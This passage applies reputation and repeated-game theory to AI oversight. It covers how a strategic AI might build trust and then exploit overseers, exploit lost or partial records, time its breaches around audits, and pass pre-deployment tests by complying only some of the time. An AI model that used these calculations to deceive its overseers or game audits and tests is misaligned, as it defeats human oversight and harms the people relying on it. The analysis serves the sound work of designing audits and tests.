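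The company may not be a patient player either. Its managers may answer only for this year's results, or a rival may put it out of business. If it has a 90% chance of surviving from one model to the next, its effective discount factor is also 0.891, and a 1% prior guarantees it no more than it could earn by breaking every promise. The company's guarantee can also fail if the line of models is a long-lived player, since fear of later punishment may then keep the models from cooperating.

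## What happens to reputation when overseers or records change

An AI that stays in service for a long time will outlast many of its overseers. Frequent changes of staff do not by themselves protect against an AI that builds trust in order to profit from it, because the reputation theorems already assume a new overseer in every period. The AI's gain from reputation depends on how much of its record each new overseer receives and how well she can interpret it.

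### Losing the record

Suppose the agency in the worked example keeps the AI's record for *N* periods and then loses all of it, perhaps because it changes its logging software. Everyone knows when this will happen. After each loss, the next overseer starts again with a 1% prior that the AI always complies.

By the doubling argument, overseers can restrict a compliant AI at most six times before they trust it, and each loss of the record allows them up to six more. A very patient AI that always complies therefore earns 2 in at least *N* − 6 of every *N* periods, an average of at least 2(*N* − 6)/*N*. This guarantee is 1.76 when *N* is 50 but only 1 when *N* is 12, which the AI could also earn by exploiting every overseer.

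The AI may earn more than the guaranteed minimum. The five-period case of the political trustee extends to longer stretches. If the record is lost every *N* periods, *N* is at least 7 and the AI does not discount future payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which a strategic AI earns a total of 2*N* − 5 between losses. With *N* = 50, it complies in the first 43 periods, randomises in the next six and exploits the last overseer before the record disappears.

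| Periods between losses | Guaranteed average payoff | Average payoff in this equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 25 | 1.52 | 1.80 |
| 50 | 1.76 | 1.90 |
| 100 | 1.88 | 1.95 |

In this equilibrium, the agency removes the AI's gain only if it loses the record at least every six periods. It would then give up a large benefit of longer records. When records last for 50 periods, each of the first 43 overseers earns 3, the most she can get.

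Losing the record also erases evidence of exploitation. If the agency will lose the record in ten periods, an AI that now exploits an overseer gives up at most ten periods of trust and then returns to the same 1% as before.

If everyone knows that the AI is strategic, the threat of later restriction fails when the record is lost on known dates, because each stretch between losses then has a known last period, as in the chain-store paradox. Unpredictable losses do less damage. If the record disappears with probability *r* after each period, the threat works as long as δ(1 − *r*) is at least 1/2. At δ = 0.99, it works even if the chance of loss is 49% per period.

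### Overseers who see part of the record

A new official may inherit a complete record but have no time to read it. *Information Acquisition and Reputation Dynamics* (Liu, 2011) studies customers who must pay to see a firm's past behaviour. An opportunistic firm behaves well until its last lapse is too old for even the customers who buy the most information to find. It then exploits its good reputation, and afterwards starts to rebuild it.

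Mailath and Samuelson solve a simple version of Liu's model with the worked example's payoffs. Each overseer sees only what the AI did in the previous period. They assume overseers start with a prior of at least 50% that the AI always complies, although Liu's own model does not need a prior that high. If the AI complied last time, the overseer delegates and a strategic AI exploits her. If it exploited last time, she knows it is strategic. The AI then complies half the time, and she delegates with probability (2δ − 1)/(2δ), which is about 49% at δ = 0.99.

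In this equilibrium, a strategic AI earns about 2 and complies in one-third of all periods, the same as the minimum Li and Pei calculated for overseers who see everything. The overseers who face it earn 1 on average, no more than if they always restricted an AI that always exploited. They take the risk because there is at least an even chance that the AI is the type that always complies, and one period of evidence is too little for them to conclude otherwise.

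Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz examined longer but still limited records in 2014. In their model, the long-lived player gains more from exploiting a partner who trusts it more. Wolitzky describes a cycle in which trust grows gradually after each exploitation, just fast enough to keep the player indifferent between exploiting again and waiting. Once the visible part of the record shows no exploitation, the player exploits its partner as much as it can.

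Overseers in the middle of such a cycle can see the last exploitation, so they know what kind of AI they face. They still trust it to some extent because it will probably behave well for now. A strategic AI is certain to exploit the overseer who sees the cleanest record. If the visible record is longer than a certain minimum, a very patient AI earns close to its commitment payoff from any point in the cycle, so exploiting an overseer never hurts it for long.

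Extending overseers' memory does not always protect them. Harry Pei has shown this for partners who see how often a player recently took each action, but not in what order. Suppose overseers see only how many times the AI exploited in the last ten periods. An AI that exploits in the same five periods of every ten always has a count of five. Each overseer knows the AI is strategic but cannot tell where it is in its pattern, so she puts the chance of compliance at 50% and is willing to delegate. The AI earns 2.5 on average. If a count of six would lead overseers to restrict it, the AI has no reason to exploit more often.

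If overseers remember only one period, an AI whose visible record always contains one exploitation must exploit every period, so no overseer would delegate to it. With a longer memory, more overseers know about each exploitation, but each has less reason to respond because it may have happened some time ago and the AI has probably complied since.

A short memory reliably helps overseers only if the AI is less tempted to exploit them when they delegate than when they restrict it. In the worked example, exploiting them adds 1 to the AI's payoff whether they delegate or restrict it. A strategic AI with a one-period record is therefore indifferent between continuing to comply with overseers who trust it and exploiting them as in the simple version of Liu's model.

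Overseers may also oversimplify the record. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson (2012) in which short-lived players assume that a strategic opponent takes each action at a fixed average rate, so they look at how often it took each action and ignore the order. If such overseers initially trust a patient AI too little to delegate, it complies until they do. It then exploits them as often as it can without making them restrict it. As the AI becomes more patient, its payoff approaches 2.5, even if no overseer had ever imagined a type that complies 51% of the time. An agency that reduces an AI's history to a compliance rate gives the AI a similar threshold to aim for.

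Officials who rely on word of mouth may often hear about recent events but seldom about old ones. The thesis *Essays on reputation and repeated games* considers short-lived players who sample past periods at random, with a smaller chance of sampling older ones. If that chance falls quickly enough as periods get older, the long-lived player always acts as if only the present period counted. The result covers games in which one action is always better for the long-lived player in the current round, as exploitation is in the worked example. This condition on the sampling chances is fairly easy to meet, so word of mouth in an office may lose old events too quickly to discipline an AI at all.

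### Learning from predecessors' decisions

An official often knows what her predecessors decided but not what they saw. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) models a similar case, in which each buyer sees every earlier buyer's decision but only a finite number of the seller's most recent actions. In some equilibria of this game, the seller earns no more than in the worst equilibrium of a single round. This is true however patient the seller is and however large that finite number is.

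The worked example shows how this can happen when overseers start out distrustful and see only the AI's last action. If the AI exploited in the last period, the next overseer restricts it. If the AI complied, she delegates with a small probability *r*. Once an overseer delegates, her successors can see that she did, and from then on they all delegate and the AI complies.

While overseers distrust it, the AI gives up 1 by complying today in return for a chance *r* of earning 1 more in every later period. Complying is worthwhile if *r* is at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is about 1% at δ = 0.99. If overseers delegate with exactly this minimum probability, an AI that always complies waits about 99 periods on average to win their trust, and about 999 at δ = 0.999. The longer wait cancels out the benefit of greater patience, and the AI's payoff is only 1.

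The doubling argument fails here because no overseer sees the AI's whole run of compliance. Each overseer can infer very little from her predecessors' decisions, since those predecessors would almost certainly have restricted the AI whatever it had done.

Random inspection can rule out these equilibria, but letting buyers see a few more of the seller's past actions does not. If an inspector checks a small share of products and gives the good ones an unforgeable certificate, a patient seller can secure its commitment payoff. Only the current buyer needs to see the certificate, because later buyers can learn from her decision to trust the seller. Telling buyers only which inspected products were bad does not work. For an AI, a certificate proves that it complied, whereas the absence of a warning does not, because only some exploitations trigger one.

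### How noise wears a reputation away

Even a complete record does not preserve a strategic AI's reputation forever if it contains only imperfect signs of what the AI did. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson proved in 2004 that short-lived players eventually learn that such a player is strategic. According to Mailath, the result requires that every sign be possible after every action, that the signs reveal over time how the player behaves, and that opponents have a single best response to the commitment type. It also requires that a strategic player would break the commitment type's rule if doing so had no later consequences.

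Suppose overseers see a good sign two-thirds of the time after compliance and one-third of the time after exploitation. The AI has a reputation of 99%, and overseers expect a strategic AI to exploit them. A bad sign lowers its reputation only to 98%, because even an AI that always complies often produces one. Exploiting an overseer therefore barely reduces trust in the AI.

Evidence against the AI still accumulates. If the AI exploits every time, its reputation falls from 99% to 50% in about 20 periods on average. An AI that exploits less often keeps its reputation longer, but it eventually loses overseers' trust too.

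The proof is by contradiction. If overseers could never distinguish a strategic AI from one that always complies, the two would have to produce nearly the same signs in the long run, so the strategic AI would have to comply almost always. Overseers would come to expect this so firmly that no single sign could change their minds. The AI could then exploit them without consequences, so it would stop complying, which is the contradiction.

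With signs this poor, overseers always restrict an AI they know is strategic, so its payoff per period eventually falls to 1. This is consistent with a guarantee of nearly 2 for a very patient AI, because the guarantee applies to its payoff from the whole game, as seen from the start. Wolitzky explains that this payoff depends mostly on the early periods, which number on the order of 1/(1 − δ), or about 100 at δ = 0.99. The AI's reputation can disappear after those periods.

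An official who takes over late in the AI's service may know its type better than any of her predecessors did. If the agency loses the record at this point, the AI regains the reputation it had used up. If overseers can see exactly what the AI did, any exploitation would expose a strategic AI, so it may comply forever and its reputation need not fade.

### Ratings and unannounced replacements

An AI may have a more lasting reason to comply when its overseers receive less information. Mehmet Ekmekci showed this in 2011 with a model in which a rating agency sees all the noisy signals about a long-lived player but publishes only its latest rating. Mailath and Samuelson describe an equilibrium of this model in which the player behaves well and customers trust it whenever its rating is high. When the rating is low, customers withhold their trust for a while. These punishments are rare, and a patient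 player expects close to its commitment payoff however long the game has lasted.

The system works because customers cannot reconstruct the player's history from one rating. A customer who sees a high rating can't tell a commitment type from a strategic type that is behaving well for now. If everyone knows the player is strategic, the rating agency cannot raise the player's payoff above the usual limit for noisy observation. In the worked example, such a rating would suit the overseers too, since the AI complies whenever they delegate.

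Overseers' doubt about whether the AI has been replaced can also sustain its reputation. Mailath and Samuelson adapt a model by Christopher Phelan (2006) to the worked example's payoffs. After each period there is a small chance that a new AI takes over, and nobody tells the short-lived overseers when this happens. Suppose the chance is 1% per period, one new AI in ten always complies, and δ is 0.99 before allowing for replacement.

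After an exploitation, overseers know that the AI they faced was strategic, but they give a 0.1% probability that it has since been replaced by one that always complies. This probability is the AI's reputation. In the equilibrium, a strategic AI randomises so that its overseer sees a 50% chance that it will comply. The first period of compliance then raises its reputation from 0.1% to 0.3%, and each later one roughly doubles it, so that it reaches 94% after nine periods. At that point a strategic AI always exploits its overseer, and its reputation falls back to 0.1%. Overseers delegate about 49% of the time straight after an exploitation and always delegate once the AI has complied again.

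While the AI is rebuilding its reputation, overseers earn 1.5 on average, more than the 1 they would get by restricting an AI that always exploits. They cannot predict when the AI will exploit them, because the chance is the same after eight good periods as after none.

Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson proved a more general result in *Impermanent types and permanent reputations* (2012). With unobserved replacements, a sufficiently patient player can secure close to its commitment payoff from any point in the game, if replacements are rare but not too rare. The chance of a replacement sets a lower bound on the player's reputation. If overseers have a 1% prior and think there is a 0.1% chance of replacement after each period, the AI's reputation never falls below about 0.001%. From there, it must double about 16 times to recover.

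The AI can therefore secure an average payoff of about 1.66 at δ = 0.99 and 1.96 at δ = 0.999, even if it has just exploited someone. Here δ includes the AI's own risk of replacement. If overseers were sure that it was still the same AI, it could guarantee itself only 1.

New model versions can create this kind of doubt. A developer may redirect a model's name to a newer model, as Google is doing with Argon, and customers may not notice. If behavior improves after a model has exploited an overseer, an overseer who isn't told about version changes can't tell whether she has a better model or the old one is rebuilding its reputation. This gives the old model a second chance, which it wouldn't get if the developer identified every version and the agency kept a separate record for each.

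Unannounced replacements may also help sustain effort. In a model that Mailath and Samuelson published in 2001, a competent firm wants to distinguish itself from an inept one. Without replacements, customers eventually become so sure of the firm's competence that one more good or bad result barely affects their opinion, and the firm has no reason to keep trying. If customers always fear that an inept firm has taken over, they continue to respond to results. This can give the competent firm a reason to work hard in every period, as long as the cost of effort is low enough. The result applies when customers respond only to the firm's current reputation and do not coordinate to punish particular results.

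By the same reasoning, a model that overseers trust completely may become careless. If overseers think the developer might have silently changed the model for the worse, a good model has a reason to keep showing that it is still good. But the developer can provide this incentive only by not telling its customers about a change that may harm them.

### When overseers decide on replacement

The replacements discussed so far happen by chance, but an agency can also choose when to replace a model. Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) analyse this choice for voters and politicians in *Replacement and Reputation*. In each period, a short-lived voter looks at the incumbent's noisy record and either keeps him or replaces him with a new politician. Good politicians always make an effort. Opportunists like holding office but dislike effort, and they get no further benefits once voters remove them.

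Kartik and colleagues note that earlier researchers treated career civil servants as the long-lived side and their political superiors as the short-lived one. An AI under a series of elected or appointed officials would likewise be the long-lived side.

Replacement can help voters by making opportunists work or by eventually finding a good politician, one who would work anyway. The incentive to work is strongest when working takes little effort, the record is accurate and politicians are patient, and there is then an equilibrium in which every incumbent works in every period. In other equilibria, opportunists keep returning to office and shirking, however long the game lasts. Voters in these equilibria sometimes remove an incumbent whose record makes him more likely than a newcomer to be good, because they expect an opportunist with a good record to shirk more than a newly arrived one.

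If incentives are too weak to make opportunists work all the time, voters in every equilibrium eventually find a good politician whom they never remove. Until then, they keep each opportunist in office until poor results convince them that an unknown newcomer would be better. Kartik and colleagues prove that voters are certain to find such a politician in all equilibria exactly when no equilibrium has constant effort from the start.

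An agency choosing among AI models can't count on this guarantee. The theorem assumes that each new politician is an independent draw with the same chance of being good. If a developer trains successive models in similar ways, finding that one is strategic is a reason to expect that the next will be too. The theorem also assumes that voters can always remove the incumbent, but overseers might not be able to remove an AI that had escaped their control.

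Kartik and colleagues warn that replacing civil servants can become a self-fulfilling norm. If staff expect to lose their posts whatever they do, they have little reason to work well, and their poor work then justifies replacing them. An agency that routinely discards AI models could start the same cycle.

### When the right action looks bad

A reputation can harm an AI that wants exactly what its overseers want. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed this in a 2003 model, which Mailath and Samuelson illustrate with a doctor who must decide whether a patient needs aspirin or a heart transplant. The maintenance agent can face the same problem. Suppose half of all software faults need a small patch, half need a complete rebuild, and only the AI can tell which. The AI and the overseer each earn 1 if the AI chooses correctly and lose 2 if it chooses wrongly. The overseer can also give the job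 to someone else, in which case both earn 0.

Later overseers learn whether the AI patched or rebuilt, but not which was right. They think there is a 10% chance that the AI is biased and always rebuilds. A good AI that follows its diagnosis gives them a payoff of 1 per job, and a biased one gives them -1/2 on average. They would therefore use the AI as long as they expected a good AI to follow its diagnosis and thought the chance of bias was below two-thirds.

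Each rebuild doubles the odds that the AI is biased. Four rebuilds in a row raise the probability from 10% to 64%. A fifth would raise it to 78%, and nobody would use the AI again after that. A single patch would prove that the AI is not biased.

Suppose a good AI has done four rebuilds and the next fault needs a fifth. If it rebuilds, it earns 1 today and nothing afterwards. If it applies a patch it knows is wrong, it loses 2 today, but everyone then knows it is good and it earns 1 in every later period. It prefers the wrong patch if δ is above 3/4.

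The overseer can foresee that a good AI will patch the fault regardless of what it needs. She would lose 1/2 on average, so she gives the job to someone else. The fourth rebuild would then be enough to stop overseers from using the AI, so it would avoid that one too. The same reasoning applies to the third, the second and the first. If the good AI is patient enough, no overseer ever uses it, even though the overseers and the AI agree completely about what it should do.

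This version of the result assumes that overseers would use any AI they knew to be good, but Ely and Välimäki also prove it without that assumption. The result still requires that overseers learn nothing once they stop using the AI. Patience harms the good AI here because valuing future work gives it a reason to choose the wrong repair.

Turnover contributes to the problem because an overseer who expected to work with the AI for years might accept a few doubtful jobs to find out whether it was biased, but one who leaves after a single job would not. The agency could help by recording whether each rebuild turned out to be necessary, so that justified rebuilds would no longer count against the AI.

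### A bribery experiment on staff rotation

An AI might also win over an individual overseer by giving her something she values in exchange for more freedom. Regular staff rotation is a traditional remedy for such arrangements between officials and the firms they deal with. The German federal government issued a directive in 1998 to introduce it in sensitive areas, and *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (Abbink, 2004) tested it in a laboratory.

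The working paper *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) describes the design in detail. Eighteen students at a time played 30 rounds, nine as firms and nine as officials. The instructions never mentioned bribery. In each round, a firm could offer its official between 1 and 9 talers, the experiment's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount, and there was a 0.3% chance that both players would be disqualified and lose everything they had earned.

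The official then chose between an honest option and a corrupt one. The honest option gave her and the firm 36 talers each. The corrupt option gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the other 16 players. An official who cared only about her own earnings in that round would always choose the honest option, so the firm would have no reason to offer a bribe.

Abbink compared 18 pairs who stayed together for all 30 rounds with players who changed partners at random each round. Rotating partners reduced the average bribe offered and had an even larger effect on decisions.

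| | Fixed pairs | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer per round (talers) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Share of corrupt decisions | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average payoff per player and round (talers) | 29.59 | 32.22 |

Officials were also less likely to return the favour after receiving an offer. The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, although the rotation data came from only nine independent groups. Each group had three firms and three officials, so players met the same partners repeatedly without knowing it.

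Under rotation, one decision in seven was still corrupt, although officials could not expect a reward from the same firm in the next round. Firms also based their offers to a new official partly on what their last official had decided. They offered on average 1.2 talers more after a corrupt decision than after an honest one, compared with 3.4 talers more in fixed pairs.

In later experiments, rotation affected officials more consistently than firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Chinese and German officials returned favours less often under rotation. German firms anticipated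 this and offered bribes less often.

The turnover in these experiments differs from that in the reputation theorems because Abbink also removed the record when he changed the pairs, so officials never learned how a firm had treated their predecessors. An AI whose full history passed to each new overseer would keep its reputation. But an official file is unlikely to mention that the AI rewards lenient overseers. Rotation could therefore disrupt secret favours even in an agency that keeps perfect records of the AI's work, unless the AI can tell each newcomer what it offers.

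Abbink's experiment also left out the drawbacks of rotation, including training and the loss of officials' familiarity with their work. For an agency that oversees an AI, inexperience could be the most serious drawback. Even with the whole record, a newcomer may miss signs of exploitation that her predecessor would have noticed, which makes the AI's conduct harder to observe.

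## Audits and tests

An overseer who cannot tell from her own results whether the AI exploited her can pay for an audit, which has some probability of revealing exploitation. In the worked example, she might ask an engineer to review one of the agent's software changes and check whether the agent ran the tests she wanted. An audit deters exploitation if the AI has enough to lose from being caught. An agency can also test an AI on staged tasks before putting it into service, but this is informative only if the AI behaves as it would in real work.

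### How often overseers must check

Suppose overseers know that the AI is strategic and learn about its conduct only from audits. In each period, an audit occurs with probability *q* and reveals any exploitation in that period. Overseers delegate until an audit reveals exploitation, and then restrict the AI permanently.

When overseers notice every breach, exploiting once gains the AI 1 and costs it δ/(1 − δ) in later periods. Here it suffers that loss only with probability *q*, so it does at least as well by complying when *q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or

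*q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

The required audit rate is about 11% at a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and 1% at 0.99. Overseers can audit a patient AI less often because it gives more weight to the years of delegation it would lose. Replacing models frequently raises the required rate. If an AI with δ = 0.99 has a 10% chance of replacement after each period, its effective discount factor is 0.891 and overseers must audit it 12% of the time.

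The agency has to choose the periods at random unless each audit can uncover everything since the previous one, for example from complete logs. If audits only checked the current period and the AI knew that they fell on every hundredth period, it would comply in that period and exploit its overseers in the other 99. If audits uncover everything since the previous one, an AI that starts exploiting right after an audit gains 1 per period until the next one and loses 1 per period from then on, so it complies if the gap between audits is short enough.

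| Discount factor | Random audit rate needed | Rate needed if exploiting under delegation earns 5 instead of 3 | Longest gap between scheduled audits that check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 33% | 6 periods |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3% | 68 periods |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 692 periods |

The AI's patience no longer helps the overseers if a single act could give it lasting control. As with the treacherous turn, the AI's choice then depends on its chance of success, whatever its discount factor. If control is worth 11 per period and failure means permanent restriction, the AI expects to gain from an attempt whenever its chance of success is above 10%. Audits must therefore catch at least 90% of attempts before they take effect.

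Audits can also be wrong. Suppose an audit catches exploitation with probability *d* and wrongly accuses a compliant AI with probability *f*, and overseers respond to any accusation with permanent restriction. The same comparison gives a required audit rate of (1 − δ)/(δ(*d* − 2*f*)). False accusations count twice because they reduce how much complying lowers the AI's chance of restriction, and also shorten the future it would lose if restricted. With *d* = 90% and *f* = 10%, the required rate at δ = 0.99 rises only from 1% to 1.4%, and overseers wrongly restrict a compliant AI after about 700 periods on average. But if *f* is at least half of *d*, no audit rate deters exploitation, because the AI expects to be restricted too soon even if it complies.

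### Rare audits and slow trust

An audit rate of 1% may deter a patient AI that overseers already trust, but it makes it slow for a distrusted AI to earn their trust. Suppose overseers start with a 1% prior that the AI always complies and see only the results of audits. By the doubling argument, they can restrict a compliant AI until six audits made during restriction have found compliance. Six audits take six periods if the agency audits every period, and 600 periods on average if it audits 1% of them.

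At δ = 0.99, the AI can use its reputation to secure a payoff of 1.88 when overseers audit every period, 1.77 when they audit half the periods and 1.12 when they audit one in ten. When they audit 1% of periods, its reputation secures it no more than the 1 it could earn by always exploiting.

Infrequent audits therefore remove the AI's guaranteed gain from reputation. This may hurt overseers, who could spend hundreds of periods restricting an AI that would have served them well. Delegating from the start and relying on the threat of an audit is also an equilibrium, and it would avoid the wait, but the theory does not guarantee that overseers will choose it.

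### Why audits lapse

When an audit takes place after the work is done, the overseer learns how the AI treated her too late to change it. Only her successors can use the result, and only if the agency keeps it. Suppose an audit lowers the payoff of the overseer who orders it by 0.5. At an audit rate of 1%, the average loss is 0.005 per period, and by deterring exploitation the audits raise each overseer's payoff from 1 to 3. Every overseer would accept this arrangement for the agency as a whole. But the overseer whose turn it is to audit gains 0.5 by skipping the audit, so without a binding rule, a short-lived overseer skips it. The AI can foresee this, so it exploits overseers, and those who foresee the exploitation restrict the AI.

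The current overseer has a self-interested reason to audit if the audit comes early enough to protect her. Suppose auditing lowers her payoff by 0.1 but, if the AI has exploited her, lets her reverse part of the damage and receive 1 instead of 0. Auditing is then worthwhile for her only if she thinks the chance of exploitation is at least 10%.

An overseer who is sure that the AI will comply doesn't audit, and an AI that expects no audit has no reason to comply. Overseers who audit only for their own benefit therefore cannot keep a strategic AI fully compliant. They keep auditing only if the AI exploits them at least one time in ten. This threshold falls in proportion to the burden of an audit, so an agency that cannot compel its officials to audit can still help by making audits easier.

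### Checking less as trust grows

An overseer who stays also has a reason to check less once an AI has behaved well for a while. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* models this with pairs of players who meet repeatedly and must give up some of their payoff to learn what the other did. Under one strategy, a player starts by checking every round and copying the partner's move. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set margin, the player cooperates unconditionally in most rounds and checks only with probability *p*. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to copying the partner for the rest of the game.

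A rival strategy takes advantage of this by cooperating until it has earned trust and then defecting in every round. If *n* rounds remain, it exploits its partner for

(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ)/*p*

rounds on average, including the one in which a check exposes it. With *p* = 0.1 and 45 rounds left, this is about 9.9 rounds.

The rival benefits from the exploitation only if it earns more than it would have by cooperating. In the model, each round of mutual cooperation is worth 1, defecting against a cooperator is worth at most 2, and mutual defection is worth 0. At that maximum, the rival earns about 20 in those 9.9 rounds and nothing afterwards, whereas 45 rounds of cooperation would earn it 45. It gains from defecting only if the chance of a check is below about 3.6%. Occasional checks can therefore be enough here, as in the audit formula, because a player who is discovered loses the rest of a long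 relationship.

The simulations in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* followed 100 players who tended to copy whoever was doing better. Besides the trusting strategy and its rival, the players could always cooperate, always defect, or copy their partner's last move and give up some payoff to check in every round. In most runs, a pair met for 50 rounds on average, and trusting players checked a quarter of the time once they had established trust. That rate of checking would let the rival defect for about four rounds.

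In the prisoner's dilemma, the trusting strategy did best of the five strategies when checks were moderately expensive. Adding it and its rival to the other three increased cooperation at every checking cost tested. When checks were very expensive, constant defection became the most common strategy, but some trusting players remained. The strategies made little difference in coordination games without mistakes, where players could cooperate unconditionally with less risk.

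Less checking also made cooperation more robust to accidents. A player who checks every round retaliates against a single mistake, and two such players may never recover from it. A trusting player overlooks mistakes in rounds she does not check. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit was greatest when players made mistakes in 2% to 3% of their moves. But reducing checks from 25% to 4% of rounds lowered cooperation in this game, although it raised it in the two games with weaker conflicts of interest.

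The paper likens the rival strategy to an AI that behaves well until its developer relaxes oversight, and the cost of a check to that of an audit. The comparison is imperfect because players in the simulations spread strategies by imitation, so none of them plans a betrayal, and both sides come from the same population. A trusting player also benefits from the later rounds that her early checks protect, whereas in a succession of short-lived overseers, the first few would do most of the checking and the later ones would benefit from it.

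### Tests that look like real work

Testing an AI before it is deployed could save overseers some of this expense. But an AI that knows it is being tested and cares only about real outcomes will do whatever gets it deployed. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, studied what a tester can achieve by hiding from the AI whether a task is real. In their main model, the tester also erases the AI's memory between tasks, for example by running separate copies or resetting the system to an earlier state. The AI understands this setup but cannot tell where in it a given task falls.

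The AI is either aligned, meaning it has the same preferences as the tester, or misaligned. Compared with staying out of service, a misaligned AI gains *R* if it exploits the tester in real work and loses 1 if it complies there. Its actions in tests don't directly affect its payoff. Because every task looks the same to the AI and it remembers none of them, it must comply with the same probability *p* in each.

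Suppose the tester puts the AI into service only if it complies in all *N* tests. It passes them with probability *p*ᴺ, and its average payoff in service is then *R*(1 − *p*) − *p*. It therefore chooses *p* to maximise

*p*ᴺ[*R* − (*R* + 1)*p*],

which gives

*p* = *NR*/((*N* + 1)(*R* + 1)).

The AI agent would never be deployed if it never complied, but if it always complied, it would be deployed only to do what it least wanted. It therefore takes a risk by complying only some of the time, and this usually fails when there are more tests.

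| Number of tests | *R* = 1: chance of compliance in each task | *R* = 1: chance of passing every test | *R* = 9: chance of compliance in each task | *R* = 9: chance of passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 60% | 36% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 49% | almost 0 | 88% | 0.2% |

An AI with more to gain from exploitation is harder to catch because it complies more often in tests so that it can reach real work. For the same reason, it also behaves better if it reaches real work.

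Unlike this AI, the one in the worked example would rather comply under delegation than work under restriction. Compared with restriction, delegation is worth 1 more to it if it complies and 2 more if it exploits. Suppose overseers delegate only after it passes one test that it cannot recognise. If it complies with probability *p*, it gains *p*(2 − *p*) on average. This is greatest when *p* = 1, so a single test makes it comply every time. Chen and colleagues deliberately focus on the harder case.

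### What survives without commitment

Chen and colleagues prove five propositions about how much the tester can gain. Several require her to commit to a testing policy in advance and follow it even when she would prefer not to, which matters for short-lived overseers. To compare the propositions, suppose the tester gains 1 if an AI in service complies and loses 1 if it exploits her, half of all AIs are misaligned, and *R* = 9. If she could see each AI's type and used only the aligned ones, she would earn 0.5 on average. Without tests, she would earn nothing, because the gains from aligned AIs would cancel the losses from misaligned ones.

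According to the first proposition, a tester who can commit and can erase the AI's memory gets arbitrarily close to her best possible result as the number of tests grows. When a misaligned AI has little to gain from service, the best she can do is keep it out by demanding a perfect score. In the example, she can do better by letting it in, because a misaligned AI is willing to enter service if it has to comply there at most *R*/(*R* + 1), or 90%, of the time. She can therefore run a very large number of tests and set the passing score slightly under 90%. A misaligned AI then complies just often enough to pass, and it complies equally often in real work. Her average payoff approaches 0.9, more than she could earn by keeping every misaligned AI out.

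The tester cannot sustain this policy without commitment. Once she knew that even a misaligned AI complied 90% of the time, she would want to use it whatever its test results, and an AI that expected her to ignore the results would stop complying. The second proposition is that tests with erased memory are still useful without commitment. In equilibrium, the tester can do as well as if she saw each AI's type, but no better. In the example, that gives her a payoff of 0.5, and two tests are enough. A misaligned AI complies half of the time, so she neither gains nor loses by using it. When the best she can do is keep misaligned AIs out, she approaches that result only as the number of tests grows.

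In the third proposition, the AI can pick up clues about whether a task is real. A tester who can commit can still exclude nearly all misaligned AIs by running enough tests, provided that every clue the AI might see in real work also appears in tests with at least some fixed probability. The clues can be fairly accurate, but none can prove that the work is real.

The other two propositions concern an AI that remembers everything. The tester can keep it unsure whether a task is a test by randomising the number of tests before real work begins. If she can commit to this plan, it works as well for her as erasing the AI's memory. For example, she could draw a number from 0 to 99 with equal probability, run that many tests, and stop early if the AI exploits her. When *R* = 1, a misaligned AI would exploit her in the first task, and she would catch it 99% of the time.

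If the overseer cannot commit in advance, however, testing an AI that remembers does not help her. If there is a maximum number of tests, the AI knows that any task after that number is real, so a misaligned AI will exploit her then. She therefore won't deploy the AI at that point unless she would have deployed it without testing. By backward induction, as in the chain-store paradox, the earlier tests then lose their value too.

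| | Tester can commit | Tester cannot commit |
|---|---|---|
| AI's memory erased between tasks | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| AI remembers, number of tests random | 0.9 | 0 |
| No tests | 0 | 0 |

The table gives the highest average payoff that the tester can reach or approach in the example. An official who answers only for her own term is unlikely to keep to a testing policy once it stops suiting her, so her position is closer to the right-hand column. Erasing the AI's memory therefore matters more to her than to an institution that can commit to one.

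The two policies also require different commitments from the tester. With erased memory, she must sometimes turn away an AI she would like to use. With a random number of tests, she must sometimes put an AI into service knowing that it will certainly exploit her if it is misaligned. Chen and colleagues consider the second commitment much harder to believe.

All five results assume that the tester can tell good work from bad in every test. This is reasonable when the work is a mathematical proof, but less so when it is a months-long project whose flaws appear later. Chen and colleagues also warn that repeatedly running an AI and altering its memory could wrong it if AI systems turn out to have welfare.

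### AIs that recognise some tests

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar model to a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned and would prefer to write insecure code in real use. It releases the AI only if no test reveals insecure code.

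How much a perfect test score shows about an AI depends on whether the AI can tell when it is being tested. Suppose the odds that it is misaligned are even before it takes 1,000 tests. If a misaligned AI wrote insecure code 1% of the time regardless of circumstances, it would almost certainly fail at least one test, so a perfect score would lower the odds of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned AI always knows when it is in a test, it can pass all 1,000 and write insecure code from the first day of real use, so a perfect score would leave the odds even.

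An AI that reasons strategically but cannot tell tests from real use falls between these cases. If complying in real use is worth no more to it than staying out of service, it does best by writing insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and would introduce about ten security flaws in 10,000 uses. A perfect score lowers the probability that the AI is misaligned only from 50% to 27%, but the tests also make a misaligned AI write secure code 99.9% of the time.

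If this AI valued complying in real use more than about a thousandth as much as it values writing insecure code, it would not risk failing and would never write insecure code.

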